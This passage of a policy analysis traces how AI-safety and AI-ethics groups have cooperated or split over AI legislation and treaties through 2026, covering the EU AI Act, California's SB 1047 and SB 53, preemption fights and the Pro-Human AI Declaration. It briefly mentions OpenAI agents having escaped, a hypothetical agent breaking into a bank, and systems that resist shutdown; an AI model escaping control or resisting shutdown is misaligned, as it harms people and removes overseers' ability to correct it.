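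Even a strict halt would not affect existing military AI. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that current wars had become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting and that the line between civilian and military uses was blurring. A program that picks targets from drone footage may need far less computation than any cap allows. Guterres wants states to negotiate a separate, binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which would address such programs directly.

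Halt advocates can't entirely give up the threat of force either. They could give routine inspections to a civilian agency, as the world does with nuclear material, and forbid it to share its findings with police or armies. But if a nuclear-armed state refused to stop and ignored sanctions, they would have to choose between letting it continue and attacking it. Critics such as Torres who want a permanent ban face the same choice.

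### Who would write the treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids other members from acquiring them. In return, the other members were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to work towards disarmament, though all five still have nuclear weapons. India, which never joined, has long called the treaty discriminatory. A similar treaty on AI could leave the United States and China permanently ahead. Its negotiations could also exclude many people the industry depends on, such as the workers in Kenya who labelled violent and sexual text to make ChatGPT safer and the miners in Congo who supply metals for electronics.

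MIRI's draft is open to this criticism. Its executive council would begin with two members, the United States and China. MIRI expects to add other powerful states, particularly those with leverage over AI development, and argues that a small council could change the rules quickly. Small states would join because they understood the danger, wanted security and access to AI infrastructure, or would otherwise face sanctions.

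Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted a summit on AI safety with Guterres in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. She complained that small states often have no chance to contribute to the rules that affect them, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). She also wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Her reason, according to the Chinese news report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (Tan, 2026), was that a state that cannot understand or regulate AI cannot protect its people, so safety and inclusion are inseparable.

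That is an argument for a share in the decisions, and it doesn't imply that companies should be free to race. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that Mottley also said participants had urged support for an international effort to keep the most advanced models under human control. She agreed that an AI company should pay for the damage if one of its agents broke into a Barbadian bank, and that her government needed a "kill switch" to shut out the company's models in an emergency.

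Her kill switch would let the buyer refuse a foreign model, whereas Aguirre's would stop a chip when its governor withholds permission. If that governor were Nvidia or an American agency, it could shut down a hospital's AI system in Bridgetown. China has already objected to this kind of control. CGTN (2025), its state broadcaster, described American plans for chip tracking as hardware-level surveillance and recalled both the Clipper chip and the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed. Barbados, unlike China, isn't powerful enough to demand its own inspectors, so Aguirre's version with several governors would help only if some of them represented countries like Barbados.

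Some prominent figures from the Global South do favour a nuclear model. The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela that includes former presidents from Africa and Latin America, call unregulated AI an existential threat. They want new institutions that draw on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, but they aren't asking for a halt. In *Governments must act now*, they also blame AI for mass surveillance and for data centres that drain water in drought-stricken areas, and call for a more inclusive debate with an essential role for the UN. Their position combines much of what the two camps want, which suggests that a nuclear-style treaty could also cover present harms.

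Unlike the nuclear treaty, MIRI's would also require the United States and China to stop, but countries would stop from very different positions. China already has DeepSeek-V3, while MIRI's ceiling would forbid Kenya from training an equivalent from scratch. Kenyan developers could download DeepSeek-V3 and adapt it, using about 3 percent of the computation used in its original training. That might well be enough for a good Swahili health assistant, but Kenya would depend on a foreign model whose original training data it had not chosen.

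Shared benefits would help if countries received them before they had to comply. Participants at Bridgetown proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Any useful pool would exceed MIRI's limit on unsupervised clusters, but it could operate in an inspected building. The chips and inspectors could be funded under the treaty. Access to these chips would be a more concrete benefit than the nuclear treaty's promise of disarmament.

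Shared chips would address the complaint about access but not the one about power, because those countries would still have no say in when the halt ended. MIRI's case for a small council holds for lowering a limit but not for raising one. Officials might have to lower a limit quickly after a technical breakthrough, and two governments could do that faster than 190. Raising a limit is seldom urgent and exposes everybody to the risk, so a treaty could give those countries a say by requiring a much wider vote for it.

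### The UN's call for a global framework

At Bridgetown, Guterres called on governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. He wants shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules, independent evaluation of advanced models and support for countries that can't yet do this work. He has also proposed a global fund to build their capacity.

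The UN chief's framework is not a halt, and he said that its purpose was not "to stop innovation or spread fear". But he also said that AI models must not develop faster than our ability to control their safety, which could justify a pause if governments took it literally. In September he had warned that isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Halt advocates use the same argument to support a treaty. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) mentions that President Trump had also got several technology executives to sign an agreement in September based mainly on self-regulation, so the government with the most influence over the leading companies was pursuing a different approach.

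A UN framework would be much fairer than a council of two. At the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion of AI before. At that year's General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

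But the UN cannot force the United States or China to comply, because each can veto action in the Security Council. Guterres said that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in a few companies and "two countries", presumably these two. Even an inclusive framework would be ineffective if they ignored it, though MIRI's council might be unfair even if it worked. In a video message to the summit, President Macron of France suggested that countries could instead use access to their markets as pressure, admitting AI companies only if they accepted the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government had signed. OpenAI would hardly notice if Barbados alone shut it out, but it would if most of those 111 countries did so together.

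## Where the camps aligned and split on legislation

By December 2026 no legislature had enacted a halt or ordered companies to give up AGI. The bills that reached a vote were more modest, and most served one camp's aims much better than the other's. When a group lobbies for a bill that does little for its own cause, that is better evidence of an alliance than a joint march, because lobbying takes staff time and favours that the group could have used elsewhere.

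### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, based a provider's duties on a system's intended use. The provider of a model with no particular intended use therefore had almost no duties, even if someone later used the model to build a program for screening job applicants.

FLI and the digital-rights groups both wanted to close this gap, and for a while they worked together on it. In June 2022 a fellow of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and an FLI researcher published a joint article, Shrishak and Uuk's *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (2022). That October, FLI and The Future Society, another group concerned with advanced AI, joined eight rights organisations in signing *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022). The signatories wanted to assign each task to the company able to do it. The developer would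 manage risks, document the model and test its accuracy, and a company using the model for something risky would provide human oversight and test it for that use.

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) reasons at the time could have come from an ethics group. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) mentions general models that had shown bias against Muslims or leaked personal data, and a chatbot built on GPT-3 that told someone to commit suicide. FLI argued that a single flaw in a model could affect all of the hundreds of applications that might run on it. It also argued that small European firms could not fix an American company's model, but it did not mention extinction.

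AI Now and DAIR made their own case for how to regulate general-purpose AI in April 2023, within weeks of DAIR's attack on FLI's pause letter. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, Gebru, Hanna and colleagues (2023) argued that much of the harm begins when a developer collects data, for instance by scraping photographs of people who never agreed to it. Customers further down the chain can't see or correct that data. More than 50 people and institutions signed the brief, according to AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*.

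Both camps criticised a loophole in the version of the law that the member states favoured, which would have let a developer escape its duties by writing in the instructions that nobody should use the model for anything high-risk. Gebru and her co-authors compared this to privacy notices that nobody reads. FLI also objected to it in Brakel and Uuk's *FLI Position Paper* (2023).

By then FLI's reasons had begun to differ from AI Now's. Brakel and Uuk still wrote about discrimination, but added that general models might help small groups make chemical, biological and cyber weapons. They wanted the law to cover systems that act and make long-term plans, and wanted developers to check who their customers were, as banks do. Gebru and her co-authors were more worried that lawmakers would concentrate on chatbots and miss more mundane products, such as a statistical model that a government adapts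 to allocate welfare benefits. They also warned against relying on narrow benchmarks.

These differences hardly mattered while the question was whether to cover general models at all. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving the models to voluntary codes of conduct. FLI replied in *Protect the EU AI Act* that such codes were weak substitutes for law. The exemption failed, and the final Act gave something to each camp. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is only presumed to belong to this group. Under Article 51, the European Commission can add a model below the threshold that is equally capable or influential, and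 can change the threshold as algorithms improve.

The camps came apart over the details. Somebody had to decide which risks count as systemic, and the Commission left much of this to a code of practice. In December 2024 CDT (2024), the Center for Democracy and Technology, complained that the drafters were giving too much weight to theoretical catastrophes and too little to discrimination, for which there was already evidence. The third draft, in March 2025, moved further the other way. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* lists the four risks that companies would have to assess:

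- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyber attacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation

Discrimination went onto an optional list of risks, along with child sexual abuse material and threats to democracy. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), politicians who had negotiated the Act protested to the commissioner in charge that they had never intended this. Rights groups objected in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) that a company could now choose which of these risks to look for, and that an outside assessor would then check only those.

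The Future Society and Pour Demain, which both work on the risks of advanced AI, signed that letter with the rights groups. FLI did not. The signatories didn't ask for loss of control to be removed from the compulsory list, so supporting them would have required little compromise from a safety group. The final code of July 2025 kept the four compulsory risks but added that companies should consider fundamental rights when looking for others. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human-rights group WITNESS called this a significant step but noted that the code was voluntary.

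The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for refusing to answer a request for information, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. When a journalist asked about OpenAI's escaped agents in September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

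In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that matter most to ethics critics, which cover high-risk systems, including hiring software. They will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for some products. Safety groups didn't cause the delay, but because of it, a law that both camps helped to broaden has so far been most useful against the dangers that the safety movement emphasises.

### SB 1047 and its unusual supporters

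California's SB 1047 was a safety bill from the start. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. The developer of such a model would have had to:

- write a safety plan and share it with the state's attorney general
- be able to shut the model down
- hire an independent auditor every year
- report safety incidents within 72 hours
- protect employees who reported dangers

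The bill let the attorney general sue if a model posed an imminent threat to public safety or caused a disaster, defined as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. After amendments, it also set up a nine-member board and required a state agency to update the computing thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The bill was far from a halt, since it only forbade developers to use or release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee pointed out that it neither licensed AI nor banned models above a certain size.

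The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm sponsored the bill together with Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic power, according to California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. More surprisingly, groups with other grievances also supported it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which has 160,000 members, and the National Organization for Women (NOW) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in favour of the bill. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI* (2024) published their letters. The service workers' union SEIU and the Latino Community Foundation also backed the bill.

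More than 125 actors, directors and musicians, including Pedro Pascal, Ava DuVernay and SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher, then signed their own letter supporting SB 1047. They mostly made the safety movement's argument, writing that grave threats from AI "used to be the stuff of science fiction, but not anymore", as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024). The week before, Newsom had signed separate bills that protect actors from digital copies of themselves, so the artists weren't backing SB 1047 to get those protections.

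The unions and women's groups connected the bill to their own concerns. SAG-AFTRA mentioned deepfake pornography and the theft of performers' likenesses, neither of which the bill addressed. Christian Nunes, NOW's president, argued that a catastrophe would hurt vulnerable people most, and told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a larger effort to hold big technology companies to account. Many ethics critics would share that aim, but they have also said for years that warnings of catastrophe distract people from existing harm. Two groups with a long record of fighting such harm repeated those warnings in their letters.

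The best-known ethics groups were much less visible in the fight over SB 1047. Neither The Verge nor the Los Angeles Times mentions AI Now or DAIR on either side. The closest thing to an ally was Accountable Tech, which had written AI policy proposals with AI Now in 2023. It sponsored a petition for the bill that more than 7,000 people signed, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. Small institutes like AI Now and DAIR may have stayed silent because they had other priorities, or because they disliked the bill's premise but didn't want to side with Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all opposed it.

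Some of the bill's opponents sounded like ethics critics but had different concerns. A statement by academic AI researchers, reprinted by CalChamber (2024), the state's business lobby, dismissed the bill's benefits as "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical". The researchers were mainly worried about the economy and California's position in AI, and they didn't ask for rules on discrimination instead.

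Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. Gebru might have made the same criticism. A year later, the legislature sent him a union-backed bill on such decisions. The "No Robo Bosses Act" would have required a human to review some decisions by software to discipline or dismiss workers. He vetoed that bill as well, calling it too broad. His objection to SB 1047 therefore gave ethics critics little reason to celebrate its defeat.

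### Algorithmic discrimination

Colorado passed the leading American law on AI discrimination in May 2024. It covers systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Developers and the businesses that use these systems must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The businesses must also assess a system's effects, tell people when they have used it to make a decision about them, and let them appeal unfavorable decisions. The law has no computing threshold, so it can cover a small program that rejects tenants even though it doesn't cover an enormous chatbot. Industry complained about the cost, and in August 2025 legislators delayed the law's start from February to June 2026.

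Consumer and civil-rights groups fought for Colorado's law, while safety groups seem to have done little for or against it. In Brussels, by contrast, FLI used discrimination as one of its main arguments, but it was arguing for a rule that would also cover much more capable models. Safety groups had no such reason to spend money on protecting tenants in Colorado.

Encode is a partial exception. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020 to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments. Its members moved from this classic ethics campaign to sponsoring SB 1047 within four years, so both causes can evidently appeal to the same people. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI, also combined the two agendas when he ran for Congress. He wanted to stop employers from letting AI alone decide whom to hire and fire,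 and to have the most advanced models independently tested for safety.

In *AI #156 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought most people should be able to support Bores's list, but he wanted more on frontier AI and was uneasy about Bores's ideas for licensing and taxing AI to protect workers. This is one writer's friendly reaction, and it falls some way short of the help that Colorado's law needed when industry attacked it.

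### Preemption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that would have hurt both camps, blocking Colorado's rules on discrimination as well as anything like SB 1047. AI Now, FLI and Encode opposed it, as did unions, children's groups and 40 state attorneys general. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill.

That vote count exaggerates the strength of the opposition. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the push for the moratorium, voted to remove it once he knew he had lost. He lost largely because Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee abandoned a compromise with him, out of concern for children and for her state's musicians. Neither camp did much to prompt her concern for musicians. Both camps belonged to an unusually broad alliance that included many Republican governors, and the alliance might well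 have won without either camp.

President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes his December 2025 executive order and a March 2026 plan that combined preemption with some protection for children and electricity customers. The December order set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It criticised Colorado's law in particular, on the ground that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers.

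The White House also opposed the safety movement's laws. In February 2026 it pressed Utah to drop HB 286, a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and popular chatbot services to protect children. A White House official told the Financial Times that the administration objected to the bill's resemblance to SB 53, California's successor to SB 1047. Mowshowitz found this absurd, since the usual complaint against state laws is that they differ from one another. By then the administration was attacking one law that ethics critics wanted and another that safety groups wanted, so the two camps had a common opponent.

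Federal bills in the summer of 2026 made the choice harder. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would make the approach of SB 53 and the RAISE Act national law. The bill includes published safety frameworks, incident reports, licences for the very largest developers and a power to order emergency shutdowns. In exchange, the states would permanently lose their authority. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz worried that a federal official could choose not to enforce the law and nobody else would be able to step in. He was reluctant to accept permanent preemption and said safety advocates "would need to get a lot in return".

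That phrase suggests how such a bill could split the camps. A safety group might reasonably give up state laws in exchange for one strong federal regulator, because a model that escapes in one state is just as dangerous in the others. A group that wants protection from biased hiring software gains nothing from a federal rule on catastrophes. If the preemption also reached discrimination laws, that group would lose the only American rules it can rely on. A narrower clause covering only frontier safety would hurt it much less.

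California's SB 53 set a small precedent for accepting preemption in return for regulation. Both safety groups and labour groups backed the bill in 2025 after legislators added a clause that stops the state's cities from making their own rules on frontier models. The clause took little away from anyone because few cities wanted to make such rules.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, avoided the problem by leaving preemption out of their AI Kill Switch Act. The 15-page bill would require large companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off its customers in a crisis. Mowshowitz supported it, although he calculated that a company could afford the maximum fine, about $20 million a day, to keep a valuable model running. The bill does nothing about discrimination, but an ethics group could support it without giving anything up.

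### SB 53 and the laws that followed

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Senator Scott Wiener used their report to write a milder bill, SB 53. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. They must also report critical incidents within 15 days and protect employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The bill also directs the state to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. It left out SB 1047's liability for disasters, shutdown requirement and compulsory audits.

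Legislators weakened it further before the final vote, according to the Assembly committee's analysis from September 2025:

- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost their protection as whistleblowers.
- Some incidents no longer counted as critical unless somebody had actually come to harm.
- Companies could send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they used internally, and no longer had to tell the public.

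The supporters stayed anyway. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill again, this time with the Secure AI Project. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that SEIU, Tech Oversight California and several groups that worry about AI going rogue backed it. An earlier analysis by the same Assembly committee lists TechEquity Action, which campaigns on technology's effects on workers and tenants. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, Merve Hickok's organisation, signed a letter urging Newsom to approve the bill. The signatories mainly argued that regulators had already failed to act in time on social media, according to StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill*.

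California's SB 53 probably had the broadest coalition behind it of any American law on advanced AI, and that coalition even included Anthropic. The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53*, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. In *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, FLI welcomed it along with SB 243, which requires chatbots to have safeguards against suicide and to remind children that they are talking to a machine.

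The coalition was broad partly because the law, SB 53, required little. Companies write their own safety standards and can change them later. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model that apparently fell short of the company's own published safeguards. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, told Dispatches that OpenAI was "just testing the law", and her group demanded that the attorney general investigate. Without SB 53, PauseAI would have had no legal standard to accuse OpenAI of breaking.

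The law's threshold may also be too high. A model counts as "frontier" only if its training took more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that is ten times the EU's and excludes most of the Claude models of 2026.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. More than 150 parents, some of whom blamed chatbots or social media for their children's deaths, asked Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it unchanged. She signed it in December, but only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report a critical incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

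Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law revives a requirement that California dropped after SB 1047. Audits could also address ethics critics' concerns, since the auditors who check a company's safeguards against catastrophe could also examine bias or the treatment of data workers. Legislators would have to add those subjects to the law, which none of the three states has done.

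### Data centres

American voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject on 3 November 2026. CNBC counted 41 measures restricting construction in 10 states, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

Ethics critics have good reason to support local campaigns against data centres, because residents are refusing a harm they can see and the companies can't claim that a future benefit makes it worthwhile for the town. AI Now has published a guide to the laws that states and cities can use to stop data-centre expansion. In December 2025 Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres, well before he proposed to ban superintelligence.

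Large AI models need data centres, which gives halt advocates a reason to join in, and some have, including the marchers in London. But many people in the safety movement think the residents are wrong about the facts. The journalist Jasmine Sun, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, spent a week among AI's opponents in Washington and heard a long list of concerns, none of which was catastrophic risk. She noticed that one of the best rebuttals to claims about AI's water use came from Andy Masley, who runs an effective-altruism group in the city. Masley defended the industry on this point even though he worries about AI himself.

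Mowshowitz agrees with Masley about the facts. He wrote in the summer of 2026 that people oppose data centres "almost entirely for the wrong reasons", and that opposing them over the risk of extinction would also be a mistake, because of indirect effects he didn't specify. One plausible effect is that companies would build elsewhere, perhaps in countries with weaker oversight. He has also asked, half seriously, how long safety advocates should keep defending an industry that attacks them.

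A local ballot measure can do little to bring about a halt, since a company turned away by one county can try the next. Enough local refusals at the same time could still slow the largest projects, and they wouldn't require inspectors, a treaty or agreement about superintelligence.

### Do the camps unite only to block?

The table summarises where each side stood. Unions, women's groups and parents have their own column because they don't belong to either camp.

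| Measure | Safety groups | Ethics and rights groups | Unions, artists, parents and others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering general models in the EU's AI Act | For | For | – | Passed |
| Compulsory risks in the EU code, 2025 draft | Divided: two joined the protest, FLI did not | Against the draft | Children's groups and writers against the draft | Four risks stayed compulsory; companies must consider rights |
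| SB 1047 | For | AI Now and DAIR not visible | SAG-AFTRA, SEIU and NOW for | Vetoed |
| Colorado's discrimination law | Mostly absent | For | Consumer groups for | Passed, then delayed |
| Federal moratorium on state laws, 2025 | Against | Against | Against | Removed, 99 to 1 |
| SB 53 | For | Several for | SEIU for | Passed |
| RAISE Act | For | Little visible part | Parents for | Passed in weaker form |
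| Data-centre measures, 2026 | Divided | Mostly in favour of limits | Residents in favour of limits | Nearly all restrictions won |

The camps seem to unite to block legislation but split over what to enact. The vote on the moratorium fits this pattern well. Blocking a law is easier because allies don't have to agree on a replacement, so a civil-rights lawyer and a campaigner worried about human extinction can both tell a senator to vote no.

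Three of the other cases don't fit this pattern. Both camps wanted EU law to cover general-purpose models, which meant adding rules. SB 53 was also a new law, and it had supporters in both camps. The data-centre measures were attempts to block something, but they divided the safety movement.

The camps appear to cooperate until a law has to say which harms matter most. They could oppose preemption, or insist that developers be held responsible for their own models, without ranking harms. The EU code required a ranking, and rights groups protested when discrimination was ranked below loss of control. SB 1047 defined harm in terms of mass casualties and Colorado's law defined it in terms of discrimination, and each drew mainly people who already cared about that harm.

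SB 53 doesn't fit this explanation well, because it is also a law about catastrophes, which it defines as roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Its supporters could probably overlook that definition because the law's main tools, published plans and whistleblower protections, are useful to anyone who distrusts the companies. The data-centre campaigns don't fully fit either, since Masley and the residents agree that a dry well is bad but disagree about how much water a data centre uses.

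The evidence has other weaknesses. The table has only eight rows, and several of the alliances were between safety groups and unions, not the researchers who attacked the pause letter. A union can support SB 1047 and then drop the issue, but AI Now, if it did the same, would have to explain why it had changed its mind about warnings of catastrophe.

The FRONTIER Act could test the alliance better than the 2025 moratorium did. If its sponsors extended preemption to state discrimination laws, safety groups could get national rules on catastrophic risk by giving up protections that matter mostly to other people. A safety group that turned down that offer would be making a sacrifice for the alliance, which opposing the moratorium never required.

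## Has a coalition formed?

Groups that lobby together against one bill may have nothing to do with each other after the vote. A coalition needs something more lasting, and the two camps could have achieved it at any of four levels:

1. *Shared signatures.* People from both camps sign the same text.
2. *Joint organisations.* They share staff, money or a committee that meets.
3. *A common legislative programme.* They ask lawmakers for the same list of measures, and turn down deals that would sacrifice an ally's part of it.
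4. *Mutual recognition.* Researchers in each camp accept that the other's work is worth doing, and cite it and build on it.

By December 2026 the camps had reached the first level. They had partly reached the second and third, mostly through unions, consumer groups and churches that belong to neither camp. The critics who had answered the pause letter in 2023 mostly stayed out.

### Agreement without shared reasons

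The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the phrase "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases in which people agree on what to do without agreeing why. One person wants to protect an endangered species because people have duties to nature, another because the ecosystem depends on it, and a third because it might yield a medicine. All three can vote for the same law, but they would probably never pass it if they had to agree on the reasons first.

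In *Bridging the Gap: the case for an Incompletely Theorized Agreement on AI policy*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed such an agreement between researchers worried about "near-term" problems and researchers worried about "long-term" ones. The two groups would cooperate on selected policies while keeping their own views. For example, a rule that companies must let outsiders inspect their models suits both someone looking for racial bias and someone looking for signs of deception.

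Such an agreement lasts until the different reasons lead to different answers in a particular case. The text also has to leave the reasons out, which is harder in this dispute than in most because Bender, Hanna and Gebru think that talk of superintelligence, even as a warning, helps the companies sell their products. They could sign a demand for inspections alongside someone who fears extinction, but hardly a text that mentions superintelligence as a real prospect. Torres doesn't object to that premise, but does object to what some advocates of a halt want afterwards.

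### How the Pro-Human AI Declaration came about

The most ambitious attempt at a shared text is the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) tried out the idea at a small meeting in Manhattan, then invited about 90 people to a Marriott in New Orleans on 26–28 January, the dates given in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Nguyen (2026) reported in The Verge article *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. Church leaders and conservative academics were there alongside union officials and people who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president. The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it, and FLI has kept the guest list private.

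FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. In 2017 it had brought more than 100 technology figures to Asilomar in California to write 23 principles for AI research, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed. This time the exclusion was "a very deliberate design choice", Emilia Javorsky of FLI told Nguyen, because companies had dominated the discussion at earlier events through their size and money. Anthony Aguirre of FLI added that former colleagues now ran large corporations racing their rivals to AGI.

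Each position in the text won approval from at least 94 percent of the participants. That is remarkable for such a mixed group, although FLI chose the guests, and the people most likely to object, such as Bender, may not have been among them. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, could not attend but helped write the text.

### Whose concerns the principles state

The Declaration has 33 principles under five headings, covering human control of AI, concentrated power, family and social life, personal freedom, and the accountability of AI companies. In February 2026, the firm Tavern Research polled likely voters on many of them for FLI. The table shows the share who agreed, as reported in Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). It groups the principles by whose concern each mainly states, which is a matter of judgement.

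| Principle | Voters who agreed | Whose concern |
|---|---|---|
| People can understand, guide, limit and override AI | 85% | Safety movement |
| Operators can promptly shut down powerful systems | 83% | Safety movement |
| Independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous AI | 77% | Safety movement |
| No systems designed to copy or improve themselves, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction | 76% | Safety movement |
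| No superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | 69% | Safety movement |
| Honest claims about what a system can and cannot do | 83% | Ethics critics |
| AI identifies itself as artificial and claims no experiences it lacks | 78% | Ethics critics |
| A way to find out why AI caused harm and who is responsible | 77% | Ethics critics |
| No undue influence for companies over the rules | 72% | Ethics critics |
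| No using AI to escape legal responsibility | 71% | Ethics critics |
| Labels on AI content that people could mistake for human work | 77% | Both |
| Liability for defects, false claims and poor safety controls | 73% | Both |
| Independent safety standards and rigorous oversight | 72% | Both |
| No exploiting children through emotional attachment | 77% | Parents and faith groups |
| No stunting of children's growth | 76% | Parents and faith groups |
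| No designs that cause addiction | 74% | Parents and faith groups |
| Tests of chatbots for suicide and other mental-health risks | 74% | Parents and faith groups |
| No replacing the relationships that give life meaning | 72% | Parents and faith groups |
| Criminal penalties for executives over banned child-targeted systems or catastrophes | 77% | Parents and safety movement |

The Declaration is therefore more than a truce between the two camps. About as many of its principles reflect the concerns of parents and churches, who took no part in the quarrel of 2023, as reflect those of either camp. It also includes more of the ethics critics' concerns than the list of invitees might suggest. Bender has complained for years that companies exaggerate what their products can do and encourage people to imagine a mind behind the text, and two of the more popular principles address those complaints.

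But FLI's summary of the poll includes nothing about racial discrimination, police use of AI, the treatment of data workers or the pollution from data centres. Gebru and her colleagues became known for their work on these subjects, and several would have been much harder to agree on in a room that included Steve Bannon's allies.

The ban on AI personhood, another of the principles, is a good example of an incompletely theorized agreement, because people can support it without agreeing on why. A bishop may oppose personhood because only human beings have souls, a lawyer because a company could blame its own negligence on the AI, and a safety researcher because a machine with rights would be harder to switch off.

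### What the poll can show

Poll respondents also chose between pairs of statements. In the main pair, one statement described AI that serves people without replacing them, with humans in charge, strong privacy rights and protection for children. The other described fast progress, few heavy rules and markets that decide what works. Eighty percent preferred the first, including 89 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 73 percent of Donald Trump's, and 10 percent preferred the second.

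The first statement combines so many attractive things that it was almost certain to win a large majority. The result shows that the coalition's language is popular in both parties, but not how many people would still choose it if it meant slower medical research or a more expensive chatbot. It also can't show which principle they would give up first, which members of a coalition will eventually have to decide.

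The pollsters surveyed 1,004 people online and reported a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points, compared with about 3.1 for a simple random sample of that size. The larger margin presumably reflects heavy weighting, and makes the poll about as precise as a simple random sample of 435 people. The majorities are too large for this to matter, but small differences in support between the principles mean little.

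The conditional ban on superintelligence had the least support of any principle in the table, at 69 percent. Only 9 percent disagreed with it, so most people who didn't support it were neutral or unsure. Nguyen reported the same level of support for the principle against AI monopolies. The central demands of the halt advocates and of the AI Now Institute were thus about equally popular, and both were less popular than an off switch.

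### Who signed

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* listed 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories by 5 December 2026. The number of organisations exaggerates the institutional support. The list that the Future of Life Institute published in April included a travel website, a sports photographer's business and an organisation called "Humanity", which appeared twice. It also included one professor's name four times.

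The prominent signatories are more impressive. Those from the safety movement include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and the leaders of ControlAI and PauseAI's American branch. Public Citizen, Common Cause, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals also signed. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability, signed too, as did Globaïa, which published the sympathetic field guide to Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL paper.

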